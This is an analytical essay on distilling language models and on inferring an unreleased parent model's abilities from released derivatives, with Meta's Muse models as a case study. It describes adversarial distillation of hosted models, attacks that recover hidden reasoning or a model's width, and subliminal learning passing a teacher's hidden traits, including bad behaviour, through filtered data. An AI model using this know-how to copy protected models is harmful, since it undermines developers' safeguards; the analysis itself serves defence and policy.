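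The measure can mislead when the starting score is very low. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, on traces from an open teacher with 7 billion. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the student rose from 0.76% to about 57%, and the teacher scored 87%, so the student closed 65% of the gap. But the student probably started under 1% more because it was untuned and did not format its answers as the test requires than because it could not do the arithmetic. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same network solves most GSM8K problems, so some of the 65% must be ability that the student already had and that almost any suitable training would have brought out.

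A better baseline is the same student after similar training without the teacher's reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, the student rose from 1% to 15%, closing 23% of the gap to the teacher's 62%. But training on question-answer pairs alone raised the student to 11%, and from that baseline the teacher's traces closed only about 8% of the gap.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI developers set up, is more optimistic. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as a transfer of knowledge and capability "with minimal performance loss". The experiments above used small students and short training runs, and a large developer could no doubt do better. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a student has most of its teacher's ability.

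### How much a student can learn

A small model can't always learn from a correct solution. To measure this, Li and colleagues took 1,000 correct solutions, showed a student the first quarter, half or three quarters of each, and checked whether it could finish the problem. The student with 0.6 billion weights succeeded 71% of the time, and the one with 4 billion succeeded 92%. On the half of the solutions that the smallest model had found hard to follow, success rose from 48% to 85% with the larger student.

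Access to the teacher's probabilities also seems to help most when the solutions are hard to follow. In a separate comparison, students trained with the reverse KL divergence beat students trained on the written text by 15.8 points when the training solutions were hard to follow, and by 8.8 points when they were easier. Heron's developer could use this advantage when training a small student like Wren, but an outsider who sees only Heron's text could not.

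Researchers have also reported a capacity gap, in which a small student learns less from a very strong teacher than from a moderate one. If this held generally, a developer might worry less about publishing a small student of its best model. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran some of the experiments behind this idea and included the students' scores from before distillation, which the earlier work had left out. Distillation made most of the students worse on five mathematics tests. The students were Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and further training on another model's solutions may have overwritten some of their abilities.

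They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average, so that the students had something to learn. When they compared teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion weights, distillation reliably helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of those, the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher, the pattern expected from a capacity gap. When they compared a teacher that wrote short reasoning with one that wrote long reasoning, the pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. When one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students matched or outperformed the other's.

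The stronger teachers helped mainly by supplying more correct examples, and less by giving better explanations. Most of these results are single runs on small test sets, so the count of eight in eleven could easily shift. But the explanation is plausible, and it means the capacity gap does little to protect a private parent. A better Heron would solve more hard questions, which would give Wren's developer more correct answers to train on.

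The benefit of distillation also depends on the training budget. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) fits formulas that predict a student's performance from its size, its training data and the quality of its teacher. It reports that when a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that point the teacher no longer gives an advantage, much as Heron-Legal added little for someone with a very large budget.

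### Which skills the prompts cover

A teacher's outputs can only convey what someone has asked it to do. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that developers can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many to send for each skill.

Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters at first found the results competitive with ChatGPT because the students had picked up its confident, well-organised style. On tests of knowledge and skill, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They concluded that developers of open models would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

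Base models have since become much better, which is what the 2023 paper recommended. Teachers also now write long reasoning traces, often for problems whose answers a program can check, so the student learns how to work through a problem as well as the teacher's style. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published small models trained on traces from its R1 model, and these small models did well at competition mathematics. Allouah and colleagues used one of them, with 7 billion weights, as their open teacher.

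The 2023 paper's finding about coverage has held up better than its title. Skills do carry over to related problems. Li and colleagues trained student models on grade-school mathematics, and the models improved at olympiad problems, but there is no reason to expect that they also improved in an unrelated field such as law.

Distillation can still pass on related skills that a developer would rather keep back. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that harmless answers about coding and defensive security may teach skills that also help with attacks. Heron's two million answers could likewise make Wren better at finding security flaws, even if no prompt asked about them.

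### How much reasoning the student sees

A reasoning trace breaks a problem into steps small enough for a student to imitate. Suppose the answer to a word problem is 72. A question-answer pair gives the student only that number, so it has to work out the method itself. A trace also gives the steps: there are 12 rows of 8 seats, and people may use three quarters of the seats, which makes 6 seats a row and 72 in total.

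Allouah and colleagues measured the difference with traces from three commercial models. The student was again Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Question-answer pairs | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement on GSM8K came from the traces. On MATH, the traces added 1 to 5 points over the pairs alone. The smallest Qwen3 model had trouble finishing correct solutions, which suggests that many of the harder solutions may have been beyond a student of this size.

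The same student scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH after training on traces from the free DeepSeek model, as well as it did with traces from the commercial models. So for these two skills, the commercial teachers passed on nothing to this student that a public one could not. That might not be true of harder skills, where the commercial models are further ahead of public ones.

Commercial developers now commonly hide the full reasoning trace and show users a summary. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, students trained on summaries improved noticeably, though less than those trained on full traces. OpenAI ran a similar comparison for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it started with the same pretrained model for both students. One learned from what users normally see (the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the model's tool use). The other had the teacher's exact reasoning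 traces.

OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better than the one trained on summaries. After a further round of training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the student trained on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further round as reinforcement learning and the computation as what the model uses while answering, but doesn't mention the reversal. OpenAI still takes the results as a sign that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills.

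*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, offers one explanation. It argues that reinforcement learning is better at raising a model's success on a single attempt, while distillation more efficiently widens the range of problems it can solve in several attempts. Suppose one student solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and another solves it in 10%, but the second also solves a harder problem in 10% of attempts where the first never does. With one attempt at each problem, the first student does better. With 20 attempts at each, the first almost always solves the easier problem but still never solves the harder one, while the second has about an 88% chance of solving each. The exact traces may have widened the range of problems OpenAI's student could solve, which would explain why the benefit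 only appeared with a large budget.

If this explanation is right, a developer that tests a student only once per problem could underestimate what the student learned. Testing it with many attempts per problem would give a better idea of what someone could get from it after more training. OpenAI's results fit the explanation but do not test it directly.

### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), found that a student can also learn things its training text does not visibly contain. In their best-known experiment, they gave a teacher a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that could refer to owls, then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A teacher trained to behave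 badly could also pass that on through numbers, and the effect appeared with computer code and reasoning traces too.

It depended on teacher and student starting from the same model. When they had different base models, Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let the teacher and student share starting weights, and let a be the small change that gave the teacher its new trait. On any set of inputs, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about Ja, where J is a matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own weights change by

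b = εJᵀJa,

where ε is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is then

a · b = ε‖Ja‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student moves towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, whatever the inputs are about. With a different starting model, the student has a different J and the guarantee disappears. The argument covers only small changes and a single step, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect survives ordinary training.

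By contrast, CTGT, a company that sells tools for controlling language models' behaviour, reported that censorship did not transfer in its own distillation study. The two findings need not conflict, because subliminal learning would not be expected to transfer traits between unrelated base models, and a student may also fail to pick up censorship if its training prompts never touch on a censored subject. CTGT has a commercial interest in the question, though, and failing to find one trait in one setting is weak evidence about other traits or settings. Developers who use a teacher with unwanted habits would still have to test the student for each one.

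Wren and Heron had different starting models, so Wren is unlikely to have picked up Heron's hidden traits through subliminal learning. This would be harder to rule out for a student that began as a pruned copy of Heron, because it would share some of Heron's starting weights. When a student starts fresh, developers can make use of the limits of distillation, for instance by distilling a model after unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) so that less of the suppressed knowledge carries over.

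Heron-Legal's weights, by contrast, are close to Heron's. If Heron is available online, an outsider could fine-tune Heron-Legal on Heron's answers and come close to the shared starting point that subliminal learning requires. In principle, this training would move Heron-Legal towards Heron in ways unrelated to the answers' subject. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect would be with a real release, but publishing one derivative could make a private parent's ordinary outputs more revealing.

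### Learning from a private model's ordinary outputs

None of this requires the developer to release weights. Anyone who can question Heron can train a student on its answers. Some companies allow this, and CNAS notes that OpenAI and others sell tools for it. The industry calls it adversarial distillation when it is done without permission. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI detected several unauthorised campaigns on its platform in 2026 and acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) found that a private model's safeguards do not fully prevent its outputs from strengthening another model's dangerous abilities.

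Developers can try to make the outputs less useful for training. Two of the defences that Allouah and colleagues tested alter the teacher's choice of words as it writes. If v(x, y) is the value to a student of answer y to prompt x, the best defence in their framework changes the teacher's original probabilities q(y | x) to

q′(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) exp(−λ v(x, y)),

where a larger λ makes the defence stronger and costs the teacher more in quality. Antidistillation sampling, a method that Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates v from how each answer would change a small stand-in student. Allouah and colleagues' own method, Product-of-Experts, uses a cheaper estimate and in effect blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model.

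Earlier studies of such defences assumed a student that weights every answer equally in training. Allouah and colleagues compared this student with one that gives more weight to the answers that help it most. The GSM8K scores were as follows.

| Defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
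| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |

Against the selective student, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by about 5 points and the student's by about the same amount. It also nearly tripled the teacher's generation time. The tradeoff may be worse for the teacher in practice, since the selective student could not choose its own prompts or request more answers.

A different defence rewrites traces after the teacher has finished them. Its developers reported that it cut the student's score on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%. Allouah and colleagues found in the published data that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The rewriting had removed most of the reasoning, which the teacher's developer could also have kept from the student by hiding it.

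Hiding a model's reasoning works only if outsiders cannot get the model to reveal it. OpenAI reports that automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they did not cover the answers and summaries that users are meant to see.

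This changes what counts as already public for the claim under test. If Heron is available through a paid service, R(P, B), the set of things within reach without any release, includes what people can learn from Heron's answers. Two million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 at an invented price of $10 per million tokens. Someone who could pay for that and the training could make something like Wren without waiting for the developer to publish it. Someone with $5,000 could buy at most a quarter of the answers.

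Wren then discloses more new information the further its developer's access to Heron went beyond a customer's. If the developer trained Wren only on the kind of answers that customers can buy, the release mainly saves people money and effort. If the developer used Heron's probabilities or hidden reasoning, Wren gives people some of the benefit of material that paying customers can't get. People could also use Wren as a teacher, as Allouah and colleagues did with DeepSeek's small model, and have it generate as many traces as they like.

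## What outsiders can infer about an unreleased parent

A rival company that cannot get Heron's weights might still want to know how far ahead Heron's developer is, and a regulator in the same position might want to know whether Heron is dangerous. Both can download and test Heron-Legal and Wren, then use the results to infer what Heron can do.

### From a derivative's success to its parent

Outsiders might infer that if a derivative can do something, its parent can too. This inference assumes that the derivative got the skill from its parent, that later training has not made the derivative better at the task than the parent, and that both models would be tested under the same conditions.

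A derivative may have skills its parent lacks, because its developer may have taught it something new. Suppose Heron-Legal can sort clauses under an insurer's private numbering scheme. The scheme was not in Heron's training data, so the skill reflects only the contracts in the fine-tuning data. Student models also have knowledge from their own pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports that strong models fine-tuned on weaker models' labels consistently did better than the weaker models.

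A specialised student can outperform its teacher on a task it gets extra training on. After distilling Wren from Heron, the developer could train Wren on contract review with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers even if Heron would not have produced them. If Heron did not get the same training, Wren's score on contract review would overstate Heron's ability.

Scores also depend on the tools and the amount of computation a model has during the test. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several agents reason in parallel. This mode scored 93.7% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, while ordinary Muse Spark scored 87.3%. The same model can also get different scores on what appears to be the same test. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) gives Muse Spark 1.0 an average of 46.2 on tasks with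 biological design tools, while Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives it 39.2. A derivative could therefore beat its parent's published score by several points because of the set-up alone.

How much a success should change an outsider's mind depends on how likely it would have been if the parent lacked the skill. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after = odds before × P(success | parent can) / P(success | parent cannot).

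A derivative's skills are most informative about its parent when the developer had no reason to teach them to the derivative. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that Heron can or cannot draft a sound merger agreement, and then sees Heron-Legal draft one. The chance of seeing this might be 90% if Heron has the skill and 60% if it does not, since training on contracts might have been enough. The ratio of those chances is 1.5, which raises the outsider's confidence that Heron has the skill from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the outsider is equally unsure whether Heron can solve a hard chemistry problem, and Heron-Legal solves one. Heron-Legal refuses most chemistry questions, so the chance of seeing this might be only 30% if Heron has the skill, but it would be perhaps 2% if Heron lacks it. The ratio is 15, and confidence rises from 50% to 94%.

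### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The argument is harder to assess when the derivative was made by training a base model with reinforcement learning. Such training supplies no worked solutions, so it may only make existing skills more reliable. If so, the base model could already do anything the derivative can, though less reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) defended roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

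pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time looks incapable on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. In tests on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew and then solved more problems. Distillation, by contrast, enabled a student to solve problems that its base model could not.

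One reply is that the base models may have guessed some answers correctly. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also sound, which they checked with another language model. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base however many attempts they allowed. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They read some of the base models' solutions to hard questions and found correct reasoning for most of those questions, so luck probably explains part of their result but not all of it.

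In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual. The trained model often succeeded on some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model was already strong in mathematics, and the results there looked more like those of Yue and colleagues.

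The two findings are compatible if short training on familiar problems mostly sharpens old skills and long training on unfamiliar ones can add new skills. Outsiders rarely know which kind of training a developer used. For a familiar skill, they can reasonably infer that the base model could succeed given enough attempts and some way to recognise the right answer. That may be enough for programming, where a computer can run the tests, but it is much less useful for a laboratory procedure, where each wrong attempt wastes an experiment.

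### From a derivative's failure to its parent

Failure is weaker evidence about the parent than success, because a derivative can fail for many reasons unrelated to the parent. Wren may be too small for a task, or Heron's answers may never have covered it. Heron-Legal may have lost the skill in fine-tuning, or kept it and stopped using it, like the copy of Qwen whose mathematics score fell to 3.6.

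Refusals make a model's abilities even harder to measure, because the model gets no credit for an answer it knows but declines to give. Meta filtered out refusals before scoring Muse Spark 1.1, and used a variant that had never undergone refusal training to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. Outsiders have to remove a derivative's refusals themselves before they can make the same estimate.

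Testing errors can also look like a lack of ability. The model card for Muse Glimmer on Hugging Face describes a case with llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, which divides its working memory among simultaneous requests. If Glimmer is still reasoning when its share runs out, it gives no answer and the program reports no error. A tester would mark the question wrong without learning that the model had run out of memory.

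The same rule as before shows that a failure by Wren is weak evidence about Heron. If Wren had a 90% chance of failing a chemistry test when Heron knows chemistry and a 99% chance when it does not, a failure lowers an outsider's confidence that Heron knows chemistry from 50% to only 48%. A failure by Heron-Legal can be stronger evidence, provided the testers have tried hard to bring the skill back. If their training has an 80% chance of restoring a skill that Heron had, a failure lowers the outsider's confidence from 50% to 17%.

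### Architecture and vocabulary

Outsiders can infer some facts about a parent, such as its architecture, without relying on its derivative's test results. The fine-tuned Heron-Legal has the same layers as Heron, but the distilled Wren reveals only its own design, which the developer was free to choose. Similar designs are also weak evidence of ancestry, because developers copy published ideas. Raschka calls Glimmer's architecture similar to that of Google's Gemma models, although Meta distilled Glimmer from one of its own models.

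Outsiders have sometimes learned part of a private model's architecture without any release. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent under $20 to find the widths of two small OpenAI models, 1,024 and 2,048, and the contents of their last layers. A model's last layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. Full lists of scores from many prompts therefore vary in only as many independent directions as there are internal numbers, and counting those directions gives the model's width. OpenAI then restricted the features that the attack used, so a similar attack today might cost more or fail.

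A tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, contains clues about the data it was built from. Developers commonly build one by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, so the order of the merges records which pairs were most common. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) inferred the mixture of languages and code from that order. They estimated that 39% of the data behind the tokenizer of GPT-4o, a private OpenAI model, was in languages other than English. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-4o's training data, because developers sometimes build a tokenizer on different data from the model.

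The weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models gave a further clue about the company's training data. The models' vocabulary extends GPT-4o's, which OpenAI had already published. It contains Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites, which researchers noticed soon after GPT-4o came out in 2024. Their presence in the vocabulary showed only that they were common in the data used to build the tokenizer. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, examined the table in the released weights that stores a row of numbers for each token. Training enlarges or adjusts a token's row when the token appears, while weight decay, a standard technique, shrinks the rows of tokens that never appear. Hundreds of tokens had rows of very small numbers and were probably absent from the training data. Some of the Chinese spam phrases had rows of unusually large numbers, so they probably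 appeared in gpt-oss's training data.

Finke also asked hosted OpenAI models about such phrases to find out whether they had been trained on them too. Any conclusion about a private model needs this step, because the gpt-oss weights only show what went into gpt-oss. A shared vocabulary makes shared data plausible but doesn't prove it. The length of a token's row is also only a rough measure of how often the token appeared, since it also depends on the optimiser and on how varied the token's contexts were.

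### Statistical tests of shared ancestry

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, devised statistical tests that help someone who has both sets of weights judge whether two models are related. The tests rely on the units in a hidden layer having no natural order. If a developer shuffles the units and rearranges their connections to match, the network computes the same thing. Two models that started from separate random weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas fine-tuning leaves the units where they were.

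The tester measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again. With N shuffles, the probability of getting a similarity at least as high by chance, if the models are independent, is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original) / (1 + N).

If none of 99 shuffles matches the original similarity, p is 0.01. Rejecting independence at that level wrongly flags about one independent pair in 100, whatever data the models were trained on. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A looser threshold of 5% would produce about 10 false alarms among 210 independent pairs.

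These exact probabilities require models with the same architecture. A second test works across architectures because it matches units by how they respond to text. It gives no exact error rate, but it still worked when models had been deliberately disguised. It also showed which parts Meta kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to initialize Llama 3.2 3B.

Neither test works on a parent whose weights are private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. It sends the same prompts to both models, counts how often their next tokens agree, and checks whether the agreement is much higher than with a set of unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found 80–90% of the related pairs.

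The first figure would be lower in a search where related models are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates come from Heron, and a test catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 8 or 9 real derivatives and about 10 unrelated models, so more than half of the flagged models would be unrelated to Heron.

Wren was distilled from two million of Heron's answers, but it began from its own random weights, so a weight test would correctly show that the two models' weights are independent. A test on answers might flag the pair as related, but it could not easily distinguish a student from a fine-tuned copy. An outsider who wants to use Wren as evidence about Heron therefore depends on the developer to say that Heron was the teacher, and which version of it.

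### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark: the scores

Outsiders usually can't check their inferences about an unreleased parent, because the developer never releases it. Meta's Muse models are an exception. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a hosted model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes this as a sharp break with Meta's earlier practice of publishing weights. On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a distilled student with 30 billion weights, and on 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, a version of Spark itself. For the 66 days in between, outsiders had only the student's weights.

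Outsiders did not know exactly which model was the parent. By August Meta had released Spark 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The model card calls the teacher "Muse Spark", and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls it only "Muse". Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that the teacher was Muse Spark, Meta's larger proprietary system, but gives no version number.

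Meta gave the student and two versions of the parent the same six biology and chemistry tests. The first three in the table cover practical knowledge of molecular biology, human pathogens and virology. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could contribute to weapons. Gemma 4 31B, from Google, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are open-weight models with no known connection to Muse. All figures are percentages and come from Meta.

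| Test | Glimmer | Spark 1.0 | Spark 1.1 | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5 | 54.4 | 53.2 | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| HPCT | 52.3 | 55.7 | 61.9 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| VCT | 37.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| WMDP-Bio | 86.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| WMDP-Chem | 75.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 75.8 | 81.9 |

Someone who inferred in August that Spark must be at least as good as Glimmer would have been right on all six tests but would have learned little. Gemma outscored Glimmer on four of the tests, so Glimmer's scores were not evidence of an unusually capable teacher. Spark 1.0 scored about 13 points higher than Glimmer on MBCT and VCT, so treating Glimmer's scores as a ceiling would also have been a mistake. Meta had already published Spark's own scores in April, so outsiders did not need to guess.

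The argument from success is weaker on general tests. The next table compares Glimmer's scores, taken from its model card, with those of Spark 1.0. The Spark 1.0 scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, as reported in Design for Online's *Muse Spark*.

| Test | Glimmer | Spark 1.0 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.5 | 88.4 | 85.7 |
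| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 22.0 | 39.9 | 23.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.6 | 51.5 | 43.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 77.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 80.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 |

Glimmer beat Spark 1.0 on IFBench by a margin small enough to be chance, and on long documents by 10 points, which is probably too large to be chance. If Spark 1.0 was the teacher, Glimmer surpassed it at a skill Glimmer was trained for, since Meta built Glimmer for long tasks on a user's own computer. If the teacher was a later version that had improved at long documents, Glimmer may have learned the skill from it. Inferring the teacher's ability from Glimmer's score would be mistaken in the first case but supported in the second, and only Meta knows which case applies.

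Glimmer's lowest score in the table, 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, shows the risk of inferring a parent's limits from a released model's failures. Spark 1.0, Meta's best model, scored nearly twice as high.

A broader measure gives a similar result. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts Glimmer at 35 on an index of general ability and Spark 1.2 at 57. Two unrelated open models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 27B, scored 36 and 38. A teacher much weaker than Spark 1.2 could just as plausibly have produced Glimmer's 35.

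The testers ran the two models at different reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis ran Spark 1.2 at "xhigh" and Glimmer at "high", although Glimmer also has an "xhigh" setting. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes using the highest reasoning effort for the Spark models, while Meta's published scores for Glimmer come from "high". Some of the gap between student and parent may therefore reflect the settings. Tests with similar names can also differ in difficulty. Spark 1.0 scored 91.5% on τ²-Bench and Glimmer scored 23.5% on τ³-Banking, but τ³-Banking is newer and evidently much harder, and Gemma scored 15.1% on it.

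### The risk ratings of student and parent

Meta rates its models for three kinds of severe risk. A model reaches "high risk" if its abilities could substantially contribute to one of several catastrophic scenarios Meta has defined. Spark's ratings in this table are from before Meta added safeguards.

| Risk | Spark 1.0 | Spark 1.1 | Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | High | Moderate or lower, from tests |
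| Cyber | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower, inferred |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower, inferred |

Meta rated both versions of Spark "moderate or lower" in all three areas with safeguards in place. Glimmer has the same rating, but for different reasons. In chemistry and biology, Spark's final rating depends on refusals and on Meta's monitoring of users, which Meta can't do when people run downloaded weights themselves. Glimmer's rating is based on a lack of ability, which is more relevant for a model that anyone can modify.

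The scores support that rating reasonably well. Besides the six tests, Meta ran Glimmer on tasks built around the obstacles that would stop a real attacker and again arrived at "moderate or lower", but it does not give the scores for those tasks in the model card.

The other two ratings involve an inference in a new direction, from parent to student. Meta did not report separate cyber or loss-of-control tests for Glimmer. It reasoned that Glimmer is "broadly weaker" than Spark 1.0, which had a rating of "moderate or lower" in both areas, so Glimmer's risk could be no higher. (Meta also considers Glimmer too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under its safety framework, and presents the ratings as a precaution.)

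This reasoning has the same gap as the argument from a derivative's success. A "broadly weaker" model can still be stronger at some things, and Glimmer beat Spark 1.0 on long documents. Cyber attacks draw on programming and on carrying out long sequences of actions. *Life After Llama*, an article on the Spark launch, identifies these as Spark 1.0's weak points, and Meta designed Glimmer to be good at them. The choice of Spark 1.0 as the comparison also matters, because Spark's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 65.4% to 92.9% in version 1.1, and Meta could no longer rule out a "high" rating. If the teacher was Spark 1.1 or 1.2, Glimmer learned from a model with cyber skills that Spark 1.0 did not have.

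Even so, Meta's conclusion may well be right, and comparing Glimmer with other public models supports it better than comparing Glimmer with its parent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, Glimmer scored 51.7% and Qwen3.6 27B scored 60.7%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of ordinary software, Glimmer scored 65.9% and Qwen3.6 27B scored 75.6%. Neither benchmark tests hacking, but the results suggest that someone who wanted a small open model for cyber attacks already had one at least as promising as Glimmer.

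The chemical and biological scores raise a similar question about the parent. Meta rated Spark 1.0 "high" before safeguards, yet Kimi K3, whose weights are public, beat it on three of the six tests. In tests of the obstacles attackers face, an unnamed open model tied with Spark 1.0 on practical execution and scored 56.3 to Spark's 50.0 on biological threats, but scored lower on chemical ones. The "high" rating describes what Spark can do, not how much publishing its weights would add to existing risk.

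### What the October release revealed

Glimmer's file gave outsiders a few hints about Spark's design in August, some of them misleading. Glimmer is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, but its parent has 816 billion weights and uses only 42 billion of them for any one token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Each of the parent's specialised layers contains 256 "experts" (alternative blocks of weights) and selects 8 of them at a time, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

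The parent is therefore about 27 times the size of its student, Glimmer, but uses only 1.4 times as many weights for each token. It accepts up to a million tokens of text at once, compared with about 131,000 for Glimmer, and unlike Glimmer, it can process sound.

Glimmer's vocabulary was probably a better clue. It has 202,048 entries, the same number as Llama 4, Meta's previous open family, so Meta seems to have reused an existing tokenizer. In August, it would have been reasonable to guess that Spark used the same tokenizer, particularly if Meta trained Glimmer on Spark's probabilities, which is easiest when the two models share a vocabulary. Anyone can now check by comparing the tokenizer files released with the two models.

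Above all, the October release made transfer much easier. Outsiders with enough hardware can now run Spark Open, study its internal values and train it further. They can also use its full probabilities for distillation, which they could not get from Glimmer's weights.

*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, describes Spark Open as the August version of Spark with further safety training to make it harder to misuse. According to the post, Spark Open shares a base model with Spark 1.3, a later version that was not part of the release. Outsiders can therefore infer much of Spark 1.3's design from the public file, and may find its abilities easier to reproduce. If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a base model can already do, anyone with Spark Open's weights has most of the raw material for Spark 1.3, but if long training adds new skills, they may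 still be missing a good deal.

The extra safety training limits what outsiders can infer about Spark 1.2 from Spark Open. A lower score on a biology test could come from refusals, and the training may have had side effects on other skills. A higher score would be easier to interpret, since training a model to refuse is unlikely to teach it biology. The published scores also come from Meta itself. Arab 48 reports, from Meta's table, that Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test and Kimi K3 scored 85, though Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools. Those figures are compatible with Meta's claim to have the most capable open-weight model from the United States, since Kimi K3 is Chinese.

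### Whether Meta had ruled out an open release

Reports that Meta had earlier judged Spark unsuitable for open release go beyond the evidence. In April, Meta found that Spark 1.0 without safeguards reached "high risk" for chemistry and biology, and it approved the model for use inside the Meta AI assistant, where the company could monitor users. Meta was assessing a hosted product, and its approval of that product was not a published ruling that the bare weights would be too dangerous to release.

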